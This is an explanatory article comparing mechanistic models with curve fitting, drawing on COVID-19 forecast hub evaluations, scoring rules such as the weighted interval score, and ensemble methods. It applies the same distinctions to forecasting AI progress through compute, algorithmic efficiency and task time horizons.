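# Mechanistic models versus curve fitting in forecasting AI progress

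## Two ways to forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, or when they will reach a given level. There are two main methods. Some forecasters project the inputs to AI development (computing power, data, investment, research labour and algorithmic efficiency) and convert them into an estimate of capability. Others extend the trend in measured performance, such as benchmark scores, without modelling what produced it. The two methods tend to agree while every input grows at its usual pace, and diverge when an input's growth slows or something new speeds it up.

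Epidemiologists have had the same choice since the early twentieth century. They can either model how an infection passes from person to person or fit a curve to the case counts and extend it. They tested both approaches on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a University of Massachusetts laboratory launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, 2022). A forecast hub collects predictions from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcome, then scores them. By 2021 the COVID-19 hub was receiving forecasts from about forty models a week.

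### Mechanistic, statistical and hybrid models

*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) defines a forecast as a quantitative statement about something nobody has yet observed, given the available data. The forecast horizon is how far ahead the forecast extends. A point forecast is a single number, while a probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes.

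A mechanistic model uses variables and equations to represent the process that produces the outcome. The standard example in epidemiology is the compartmental model, which divides a population into states such as susceptible and infectious and moves people between them. A statistical model, or curve fit, extends a pattern found in past values of the outcome without representing the process behind it. One common family, ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), predicts the next value from a weighted combination of recent values and recent forecast errors.

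A mechanistic model can forecast a future unlike the past. It can also work with very little data, which matters at the start of an outbreak, and a modeller can change one of its parameters to represent a school closure or a vaccine. But its forecasts can go wrong if it misrepresents the mechanism. Every such model simplifies the real process, and Lauer and colleagues warn that a model with many parameters may suffer more from a wrong assumption than a flexible statistical one. Where long records exist, a statistical model may use them better, as long as the future resembles the past. In 2020 Lauer and colleagues found few studies that compared the two approaches directly.

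Most working models fall somewhere between these poles. NFIDD's *Forecasting models*, a session from a course on forecasting outbreaks, compares a more mechanistic and a more statistical version of the same renewal model. In a renewal model, new infections equal a weighted sum of past infections multiplied by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The more mechanistic version scales the reproduction number by the share of people still susceptible. The more statistical version lets it follow its own recent trend, plus random noise. On a simulated outbreak, the more mechanistic version followed the downturn well but consistently predicted too many cases. The more statistical version responded to the downturn more slowly and occasionally predicted explosive growth that never came. The teachers caution that they knew how the outbreak ended and chose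 the mechanism to match.

Models that mix the two approaches are called hybrid or semi-mechanistic. Such a model can have a mechanistic structure and still forecast like a curve fit. For example, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, ran a renewal model in real time and held the reproduction number constant from the forecast date onward. The model's equations described infection, but its forecasts amounted to continuing the latest exponential trend.

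### The SIR model against an exponential curve

The simplest compartmental model of an epidemic has three states: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R), the last for people who have recovered with immunity or died. Let each letter stand for a fraction of the population. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The term βSI is the flow of new infections. An infection requires a susceptible person to meet an infectious one, so the flow is proportional to the product of the two fractions. The transmission rate β combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. The term γI is the flow of people out of the infectious state, and 1/γ is the average time a person stays infectious. Whatever leaves one state enters the next, so the three fractions always add up to one. The model assumes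 that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that β and γ are fixed.

Factoring out I turns the middle equation into dI/dt = (βS − γ)I. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. Each infection removes a susceptible person, so S falls and growth slows, stopping when S reaches γ/β. The inverse of that fraction, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number R₀, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

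In a hypothetical population of one million, 100 people are infected. The transmission rate is 0.3 a day and the recovery rate is 0.1 a day, so people stay infectious for ten days on average and R₀ is 3. Infections at first grow by 20% a day, compounded continuously, and double about every 3.5 days. One forecaster fits an exponential curve to the first days and extends it, while another solves the SIR equations.

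| Day | People infectious, exponential curve | People infectious, SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 739 | 738 |
| 20 | 5,460 | 5,390 |
| 30 | 40,300 | 36,900 |
| 40 | 298,000 | 175,000 |
| 46 | 990,000 | 278,000 |
| 50 | 2,200,000 | 300,000 |

The exponential curve passes the whole population around day 46. The SIR epidemic peaks at about day 50. Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, derives the height of the peak by dividing the equation for I by the equation for S, which removes time from the problem. For an outbreak that starts small the result is

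$$I_{\max} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{R_0} - \frac{\ln R_0}{R_0}$$

With R₀ = 3, this gives 0.30, or 300,000 people infectious at once. Infections then decline, and about 6% of the population never catches the disease.

For the first three weeks a forecaster could not tell the two curves apart. On day 20 they differ by a little over 1%, far less than the error in any real case count. The forecasts differ because the SIR modeller knows that the population is one million and that all of it was susceptible, which the case counts do not show. The mechanistic forecast is only as accurate as that outside knowledge. In a population of ten million, the same 100 cases would produce almost the same early curve, but the peak would come about eleven days later and reach three million.

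Even with the right equations, the parameters must be estimated, and early data constrain them poorly. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an SIR epidemic with a transmission rate β of 0.21 and a recovery rate γ of 0.07, so the true R₀ was again 3. They fitted the model 1,000 times, each time with new noise added to the daily infections. The estimates lay along a line on which the growth rate, β − γ, hardly changed, so the data determined little beyond that rate. Estimates of R₀ ran from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until more than half the population had caught the disease. In the formula above, those values give peaks of 13% and 48% of the population.

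Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one can forecast an epidemic's turning point while it is still growing. They added confinement to the SIR model and fitted it to Spanish case data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into a national lockdown. The model matched the past closely, but its 95% range for the future ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown as it then stood would bring the epidemic to a peak. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the rules on 30 March. The range of possible futures was still wide when they repeated the exercise on error-free artificial data, so noisy data were not the whole explanation.

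Forecasters reduce part of this problem by state resetting, which means correcting the model's current numbers of susceptible and infectious people to match the latest data before each new forecast. This stops early errors from accumulating, but it does not help when a parameter is about to change. Parameters often change because of the epidemic itself. Deaths make people cautious, which lowers β, and deaths then fall. This is a feedback, a loop in which an outcome changes its own cause. The basic SIR model includes only one feedback, the depletion of susceptible people, and leaves out this behavioural one.

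### Scoring a probabilistic forecast

Hubs collect ranges because single numbers leave out so much uncertainty. Teams in the US hub report 23 quantiles, made up of the median and both ends of eleven central intervals ranging from 10% to 98%. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to score forecasts of this form, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, describes this method as the de facto standard.

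The method starts from a single interval. Let a forecaster state an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. For a 50% interval, α is 0.5. The interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The forecaster pays for the width of the interval and pays again, in proportion to the distance, when the outcome falls outside it. The penalty for a miss is steeper for intervals that claim more certainty of containing the outcome. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the error of the median m:

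$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 deaths next week, with a 50% interval of 80 to 120, and 130 people die. The interval is 40 wide. The outcome is 10 above its upper end, and multiplying this by 2/0.5 = 4 gives a penalty of 40, so the interval score is 80. The WIS is (0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 80) / 1.5 = 23.3. A second forecaster has the same median but an interval of 95 to 105. The width is 10 and the penalty for missing by 25 is 100, so the interval score is 110. The WIS is (0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 110) / 1.5 = 28.3, which is worse because the second forecaster was overconfident. If 102 people had died, the narrower interval would have scored better, with a WIS of 2.3 against 7.3.

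The WIS is measured in the units of the data, here deaths, and equals the ordinary absolute error when a forecaster gives only a median. It is also a proper score, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Other proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compared a broad forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80 when the outcome was 190. The broad forecast did better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. The narrower one did better on the WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because its quantiles lay closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues think closeness matters more to someone planning hospital beds, but they grant that the logarithmic score may be better where a single bad miss is very damaging.

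A WIS of 23 is hard to interpret on its own because scores grow with the numbers being forecast, so they are worse in weeks with many deaths. Evaluators therefore compare each model with a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that a model must beat to show skill. The US hub's baseline uses last week's count as its median and sets its intervals from the size of past weekly changes. Relative WIS is a model's score divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. The US hub's combined forecast reached 0.61 for deaths, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Teams also skip weeks, and a plain average would favor a team that skipped the hard ones. To correct for this, evaluators compare models in pairs on the dates both covered and take the geometric mean of the resulting ratios, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* explains.

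The meaning of a relative score depends on the baseline. *EpiFlow* uses an ARIMA model. Bosse and colleagues divide by the score of a combined forecast from several teams, which is usually much harder to beat than a forecast of "no change". A relative score of 0.9 in one study may therefore represent more skill than 0.7 in another.

A combined forecast of that type is called an ensemble. The German and Polish hub usually built its ensemble by taking the median of the teams' submitted values for each quantile. Evaluators also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a given interval. A well-calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals contain the outcome about 95% of the time.

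Modellers can also score forecasts on past data in a backtest, where they run the model as if the later outcomes were unknown. Backtests are easy to run and allow fair comparisons on identical data, but the modeller usually knows roughly what happened and can build that knowledge into the model, as the NFIDD teachers admitted to doing. Teams that submit forecasts to a hub in real time can't do this because they don't yet know the outcomes.

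### Forecasts and conditional projections

Solving the SIR equations with β fixed at 0.3 shows that 300,000 people would be infectious at once around day 50 if nobody changed their behaviour. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls this a scenario projection. It describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually without giving a probability that they will. A forecast is unconditional, so its stated range has to account for the chance that people stay at home or that a new variant arrives.

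The difference between a forecast and a projection determines what can fairly be scored. If the government closes schools and the epidemic shrinks, a forecast of 300,000 was wrong, but a projection that assumed schools would stay open was not tested. Lauer and colleagues note that a forecast can also cause its own failure by alarming officials into action. The organisers of the US hub explicitly asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer and colleagues report that in practice most teams' predictions depended on assumptions about policy and behaviour, some of them unstated.

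Extending a trend is also conditional, because it assumes the trend will continue. For this reason, *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, a study of chickenpox in Nanjing, calls its figures for 2026 and 2027 a projection. It uses "forecast" only for predictions that were checked against observed cases.

Runge and colleagues describe how to turn a projection into a forecast. The modeller chooses scenarios that together span the important uncertainties, gives each a probability, and combines the results using those probabilities as weights. As evidence arrives, the modeller updates the weights. The hard part is choosing the probabilities, which the epidemic model does not supply.

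### The same terms in AI forecasting

In AI, the input model corresponds to the compartmental model. It projects the drivers of progress and converts them into capability. Output extrapolation corresponds to the curve fit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs: compute (the computing resources used to develop and run AI), algorithmic advances, and data. All three depend on investment and research labour. The outputs are measures of performance, such as benchmark scores or the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic advances into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles with the same chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill,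 Snodin and Becker (2025) write the link between inputs and outputs as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the efficiency multiplier, Y is the measured performance and F is the function that converts AC into Y. No theory determines F in the way that the infection process determines βSI, so they infer its shape from past data. Their input model is therefore a hybrid whose last step is a curve fit.

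Estimates of how fast effective compute grows depend heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold growth a year, which they regard as conservative. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of algorithmic progress alone run from 3 to 60 times a year. The factors may also not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured in language models (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If that is right, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic gains, and a forecaster who projected the two separately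 would overestimate progress.

"Horizon" has different meanings in AI evaluation and forecasting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's task time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. Task time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecast horizon is the calendar time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. For example, a prediction made in December 2026 that AI systems will complete one-month tasks by December 2028 has a forecast horizon of two years and concerns a task time horizon of one month.

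## Epidemic forecast hubs: results up to four weeks ahead

The COVID-19 hubs used a design that epidemiologists had adapted from climate research and had already used for dengue and seasonal influenza (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started its influenza programme, FluSight, in 2013. The US COVID-19 hub followed in 2020, and a European hub began collecting forecasts for 32 countries in March 2021.

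### The weekly cycle

In the European hub, each round began on a Sunday, when the complete case and death counts for the past week came out. Teams then had two days to submit forecasts. Each target was the number of new cases or new deaths in one country one, two, three or four weeks ahead, which made 256 targets. For each target, a team could give up to 23 quantiles, as in the US hub. A program checked the submitted files for impossible values, such as a 90% quantile lower than the 80% quantile.

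Anyone could take part, and the organisers also wrote to forecasting groups they knew of in Europe and the United States. Each team supplied a short description of its method with its first submission. Researchers later used those descriptions to classify the models as mechanistic or statistical.

The organisers built the ensemble one quantile at a time. At first they used the mean of the teams' values, but a few wildly wrong forecasts widened the ensemble's intervals, so on 26 July 2021 they switched to the median. If three teams' central estimates were 100, 120 and 900 deaths, the mean would be 373 and the median 120. When Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues later tried other ways of combining the forecasts, using the median instead of the mean made more difference than any scheme for weighting teams by their past scores.

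### Scores against a forecast of no change

The US hub's organisers scored 79 weeks of death forecasts, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, for the whole country, the 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Twenty-eight models submitted regularly enough to be included, among them the ensemble and two deliberately naive models. Eighteen beat the no-change baseline. Apart from the ensemble, seven models had a relative WIS of 0.75 or less.

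Models did better relative to the baseline as the forecast horizon lengthened. At one week ahead, the baseline's average WIS was 35.8, and 11 models beat it. At four weeks, the baseline's error had roughly doubled, to 70.1, and 19 models beat it. Deaths rarely change much in a week, so a forecast of "no change" is much harder to beat one week ahead than four. Beyond four weeks, the comparison between types of model changes again. Nearly all the models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

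Case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of them, made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. These counts do not support the abstract's statement that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline. Six teams beat it at both scales. Two were ensembles, and the others included a growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory and CU-select, one of only three evaluated models whose makers assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

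Most teams were also far too confident. No team's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time, and one team's 95% intervals contained it only 23% of the time.

Errors were largest when the epidemic was changing fast. Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the current reproduction number to classify each week in each place as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the true count less than half the time. The CDC published its last case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron cases surged. Those forecasts had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the whole period, and in most places the true count lay outside the 95% interval at every forecast horizon, even one week ahead.

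COVID-19 deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they lag infections. Most people who will die of the disease in the next two weeks have already caught it, and many already appear in the case counts. Nearly all the death models in the US evaluation used case data. Case forecasters have no equally good early signal, because a case report is itself one of the first signs of an infection. The European results fit this explanation. The ensemble's performance declined from one week ahead to four for cases but held steady for deaths, and Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues advise users to put more weight on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks. Forecasters using either mechanistic models or curve fitting have an advantage when they can observe a driver that changes before the outcome does and know roughly how long the delay is.

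### Sorting the models by structure

Some of the best individual models of US deaths had mechanistic components, and others mostly continued recent trends. Different models led in different phases of the pandemic. The evaluators had not set out to compare the two kinds of model.

Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, compared types of model using 181,851 probabilistic predictions from 47 models. The predictions came from two years of European forecasts, from 8 March 2021 to 10 March 2023. They placed each model in one of five classes: agent-based (a simulation of individual people), mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical, or other. They also recorded whether each team forecast for one country or several, on the theory that a team forecasting for only one can adapt its model to local conditions.

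They calculated the WIS after taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the observed counts. On the natural scale, one week of poor forecasts for Germany at the height of a wave can outweigh a year of poor forecasts for Iceland. On the log scale, the score measures relative error. A central forecast of 200 when the outcome is 100 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 20,000 when the outcome is 10,000, since both are too high by a factor of two. The log scale also suits a process that grows by multiplication, because a given error in the growth rate then gets about the same penalty in a small country as in a large one.

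The classes of model appeared to differ on unadjusted scores, but teams chose which countries and weeks to forecast, and some were harder to forecast than others. Suppose a team using a statistical model and a team using a mechanistic model both score 0.1 on a log scale when an epidemic is steady and 0.4 when it is turning. The statistical team averages 0.16 if it makes 80% of its forecasts in steady periods, and the mechanistic team averages 0.34 if it makes 80% of its forecasts around turning points. A table of averages would show the statistical model with less than half the error, although both teams forecast equally well.

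Sherratt, Grah and colleagues corrected for this with a generalised additive mixed model, a regression in which several influences on the score add up and some of them can follow curves instead of straight lines. In outline it has the form

$$s = \mu + a_{\text{structure}} + b_{\text{scope}} + f(\text{epidemic situation}) + g(\text{country, time}) + h(\text{forecast horizon}) + u_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon$$

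Here s is the score of one forecast and μ is the overall average. The terms f, g and h estimate how hard that forecast was for anyone to make, given the state of the epidemic, the country and date, and how far ahead the forecast was. The quantity of interest is a, the remaining difference between classes of model, and b is the difference between single-country and multi-country teams. In the example of the two teams, the regression would attribute the whole gap to the epidemic situation and estimate a as zero for both classes.

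Real forecasts gave a similar result, with little difference in average performance between the model classes after adjustment. Single-country models did better than multi-country ones, but the evidence was weak. An earlier draft, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*, ranked statistical models slightly ahead of the other types on deaths, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

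The term u matters as much as the adjustment for difficulty. It gives each model its own level of skill, whatever its class. Without it, the regression would treat all 181,851 predictions as independent evidence about model structure. But they come from only 47 models in five classes, and a team that forecasts well in Poland in May will probably forecast well there in June. A few strong teams could therefore make their whole class look better. *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, a first version of the study that covered only deaths and 39 models, shows how fragile such a result can be. Without the term for individual models, single-country and multi-country teams appeared to differ (p = 0.02), but the difference faded when forecasts made around anomalous data were also removed (p = 0.39). With the term, the study found no effect, with or without those forecasts.

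Although the average difference between classes was small, performance varied considerably between individual models. In the first version of the study, mechanistic models had the widest range of scores. Some beat the median ensemble of all models, and others had up to three times its error. The 2025 analysis also left substantial variation between models unexplained. Knowing a model's class therefore helped little in predicting how well it would do.

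An additive regression can also miss an advantage that appears only in certain conditions. If mechanistic models did better at turning points and worse in steady periods, the two effects could cancel out in the average for the class. Sherratt, Grah and colleagues acknowledge that they probably did not adjust fully for such interactions. Their finding is strong evidence that neither kind of model has a general advantage at one to four weeks, but much weaker evidence about any particular phase of an epidemic.

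### MechBayes, a compartmental model with a moving transmission rate

One of the best-scoring models of US deaths shows how a mechanistic and a statistical approach can work together. MechBayes, which a team including the hub's organisers submitted from May 2020, extends the SIR model. People who catch the virus first enter an exposed state (E), in which they are infected but not yet infectious. Those who will die pass through a waiting state (D₁) before the model counts them as dead (D₂). In a population of N people the equations are

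$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta_t S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta_t S I}{N} - \sigma E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (1-\rho)\gamma I, \qquad \frac{dD_1}{dt} = \rho\gamma I - \lambda D_1, \qquad \frac{dD_2}{dt} = \lambda D_1$$

The rates σ, γ and λ set the average time spent in each state, and ρ is the share of infected people who die. The modellers take these values mostly from medical studies and adjust them only a little to fit the data.

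The transmission rate β is the exception. MechBayes lets it take a new value every day:

$$\log \beta_{t+1} = \log \beta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here ε is random noise. The equation doesn't model why transmission changes. Lockdowns, masks, school holidays and fear all appear as changes in β, which the model infers from reported cases and deaths. A second series of the same kind tracks the share of infections that testing detects, so the model doesn't have to interpret a rise in cases caused by more testing as a rise in infections.

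When forecasting, MechBayes stops the drift in β and fixes it at its average over the last ten days of data. Its developers did not try to predict changes in behaviour. The pool of susceptible people usually shrinks only a little over four weeks, so the forecast largely continues the latest growth rate, as the renewal model in the German and Polish study did. The mechanism still contributes the delays between infection, detection and death, which the model uses to predict deaths from recent cases. Refitting the model each week is also a form of state resetting.

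MechBayes was the only individual model in the US death evaluation whose 95% intervals contained the outcome close to 95% of the time. Only MechBayes and the ensemble ranked among the three most accurate models in three of the four phases of the pandemic. When its developers compared it with simplified versions on past data, it clearly beat a classical compartmental model with the same basic structure. Because the two share a mechanism, the gain must have come from the flexible parts and the way they fit the data.

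A free transmission rate makes a model's forecasts vulnerable to changes in how deaths are reported. On 25 June 2020, New Jersey reported nearly 1,600 deaths in one day because it had begun to include probable COVID-19 deaths. A model fitted to such a jump would estimate that the virus was suddenly spreading much faster. MechBayes's developers therefore reviewed the forecasts each week, searched for news of reporting changes and spread the excess deaths over earlier days by hand, so part of the model's score is due to these manual corrections.

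### Where outside information helped and where it failed

If the two kinds of model do about equally well on average, the case for using a mechanistic model depends on how it does in particular situations. The clearest examples come from Australia, because a few teams there worked closely together and knew one another's models in detail. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluate about 100,000 predictions of daily cases that they produced for the government between July 2020 and December 2022. Three of their four models were mechanistic: two compartmental models and a branching process, which simulates each case infecting further cases. The fourth, from Monash University, was an autoregression trained on case counts from around the world.

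Each model was compared with the ensemble using a score closely related to the WIS, counting only days with at least one case. A score of 0 means as good as the ensemble, and a negative score means worse. The autoregression had a median of 0.002, and the three mechanistic models had medians of −0.07, −0.14 and −0.19. Mechanistic models did better than the ensemble in long stretches without cases. Because there was only one statistical model and three mechanistic ones, these results are better evidence about the four teams' models than about the two methods in general.

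In early June 2022 cases were falling across Australia, and the mechanistic forecasts reported on 11 June showed them continuing to fall in every state and territory. On 16 June the modellers received genetic data from New South Wales, which they used to estimate how much more easily the new BA.5 variant spread than its predecessors. After they added this estimate to the mechanistic models, the next forecasts showed cases rising in every state and territory, although case counts were not yet rising. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. A model fitted only to case counts could not have used the genetic data, because it has no parameter for how easily a variant spreads.

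This is a single episode, and Moss and colleagues are describing their own forecasts. They also report that their forecasts for the first Omicron wave, six months earlier, put the peaks about two weeks too late and had intervals that were too narrow. This was partly because the mechanistic models did not account for how much less protection vaccines gave against Omicron, for rapid changes in testing, or for the drop in contacts over the school holidays. A new variant had changed the process in both waves, but the mechanistic models anticipated the turn only in the wave where the modellers had measured the change.

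The University of Melbourne's compartmental model scored 37% worse than the ensemble before the August 2020 peak in Victoria and 31% better after it. Before the peak, the upper range of its forecasts showed continued exponential growth, far above what followed. After the peak, it confidently forecast a sustained decline, while the other models gave uncertain forecasts that tended to be too high.

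### Why ensembles score well

The ensemble was among the best forecasts in nearly every evaluation because ensembles avoid large errors. In Europe it beat 83% of the participating models' scores on cases and 91% on deaths. In Australia it was the best or second-best forecast about two-thirds of the time, though it was rarely the best. Similarly, the US death ensemble ranked in the top half of models for more than 85% of the outcomes it forecast, but it was the single best forecast less often than any other model.

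Some of this follows from arithmetic. If one model is too high and another is too low, their average is closer to the truth than a typical one of them. The size of the gain depends on how often the models err in the same direction. Suppose N models are unbiased and equally accurate, and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one model's error, is

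$$\sqrt{r + \frac{1 - r}{N}}$$

| Models averaged | Errors unrelated (r = 0) | r = 0.60 | r = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 28 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Combining 28 models would reduce the error by four-fifths if their errors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.60 between their errors, the reduction is about a fifth, and combining only four models achieves three-quarters of that reduction.

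Real forecasts look much more like the right-hand columns. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of models that forecast US cases from July 2020 to December 2022. The average over all pairs was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within a group was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. Many pairs exceeded 0.95, while correlations between groups were often weak or negative. They conclude that dozens of submissions amounted to a few families. Individual correlations are hard to compare because not all the pairs cover the same dates, but the pattern held when they included more models. With 58 models in 20 groups, one group of 14 still had an average correlation of 0.86.

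Dudley and Eisenberg argue that teams arrive at similar forecasts because each tries to minimise its own error and most use the same case, hospital and death counts. This limits how much combining the forecasts in an ensemble can improve accuracy. On US deaths, the ensemble's average error was 66% of the baseline's, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median one. FluSight's ensemble came second in the 2021 season and fifth out of 17 in 2022. An ensemble is still the sensible choice for a public health agency, because the agency cannot know in advance which model will be most accurate.

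Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, tested how many models an ensemble needs, using a year of European forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. They built ensembles from every combination of available models whose forecasts overlapped on enough dates. Accuracy improved most between two and four models and little or slowly after that, much as expected from the column for a correlation of 0.60. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the baseline. Choosing the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks gave no consistent gain over including every model, perhaps because a model's recent accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its next forecast. They recommend collecting about four to six models and taking an unweighted median.

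Becker and colleagues also compared ensembles of a single type (all mechanistic, all semi-mechanistic or all statistical) with mixed ones. The mixed ones had no clear advantage, though few single-type ensembles were available, so they could have missed a modest benefit. If mechanistic and statistical models made different mistakes that cancelled out, mixing them should have helped. One explanation is that models of different types can make the same mistake. Two models that both extend the latest growth rate will miss the same turning point even if only one of them includes a susceptible population. But Becker and colleagues also measured diversity directly, as the distance between the models' forecasts, and again found no clear link with accuracy. Disagreement helps when the models are about equally good, but in a small pool a forecast far from the rest may simply be a bad one.

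A model's assumptions about the next few weeks may be a better guide to its errors than whether it is mechanistic or statistical. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* examined ensembles built only from statistical models. Models that assumed a growth rate contributed most to the ensembles while an epidemic was rising or falling. Models that assumed a flat line or a continued time-series pattern helped when the waves were noisier.

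### Who took part

The hubs scored forecasts made under real conditions, but they did not assign methods to teams or hold anything else constant. Teams volunteered, chose which countries and weeks to forecast, and joined and left over time. In the US evaluation of case forecasts, 67 teams submitted forecasts, and about a third met the requirements for analysis. The European hub collected forecasts from 48 models in its first year, and its organisers compared 29 of them with the ensemble. Becker and colleagues limited their study to five of the 32 countries because the others had too few models. In their data, teams forecasting deaths were slightly more likely to skip the following week after a run of poor scores, so the submitted forecasts may slightly overstate the teams' accuracy.

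Comparisons between types of model are also affected by other differences between the teams. Two teams that both describe their models as "mechanistic" may differ in their data, their computing power, and the hours they spend each week looking for reporting errors, as the MechBayes team did. Teams said little about this in the short descriptions they gave the hubs, and Sherratt, Grah and colleagues ask future hubs to encourage a wider range of methods and to document them properly. Adjusting for difficulty can allow a fair comparison between a forecast for Poland in a quiet week and one for France in a surge, but it cannot separate the effect of a method from the effect of the team using it. That would require the same researchers to run both kinds of model on the same data.

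## Epidemic forecasts five to twenty weeks ahead

About half of the models that forecast US deaths stopped at four weeks. A wave can rise, peak and collapse within three or four months, so a forecaster looking that far ahead needs some explanation of what makes it turn from growth to decline. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) examined forecasts up to twenty weeks ahead in two studies. In the first, they sorted the US hub's models by structure and compared their errors. In the second, they built their own small model and removed its features one at a time.

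### Sixty-one death models, sorted by structure

The first study covers 490,210 point forecasts of weekly deaths that 61 models made between April 2020 and March 2021 for the country and its states and territories. Two of the researchers independently classified the models from each team's published documentation and agreed 90% of the time. About half of the modelling groups used compartmental models, 38% used non-mechanistic ones such as regressions, time-series models and machine learning, and 12% submitted ensembles.

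They split the compartmental models by whether the team used state resetting. One team, BPagano, reset its model's states by working backwards from deaths. It shifted recent deaths back in time and divided them by the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) to estimate how many people had caught the virus each day. It then added up the infections from days recent enough that those people would still be infectious. Only 9% of the models reset their states in this or a similar way.

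Rahmandad and colleagues measured each forecast's absolute error per head of population, took its logarithm, and compared it with the error of a constant forecast, in which every future week has the same number of deaths as the last observed week. They compared models only on the same place, date and forecast horizon, so that no class gained from having easier targets. The supplement, titled *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, lists the results as differences in log error. Converted to percentages, they give each class's typical error relative to the constant forecast:

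| Weeks ahead | Ensembles | Non-mechanistic | Compartmental, no resetting | Compartmental, with resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13% | +15% | +25% | +6% |
| 2 | −1% | +4% | +10% | −7% |
| 4 | −4% | 0% | 0% | −16% |
| 6 | +8% | −3% | −6% | −17% |
| 8 | – | +3% | −2% | −22% |
| 10 | – | +11% | −6% | −16% |
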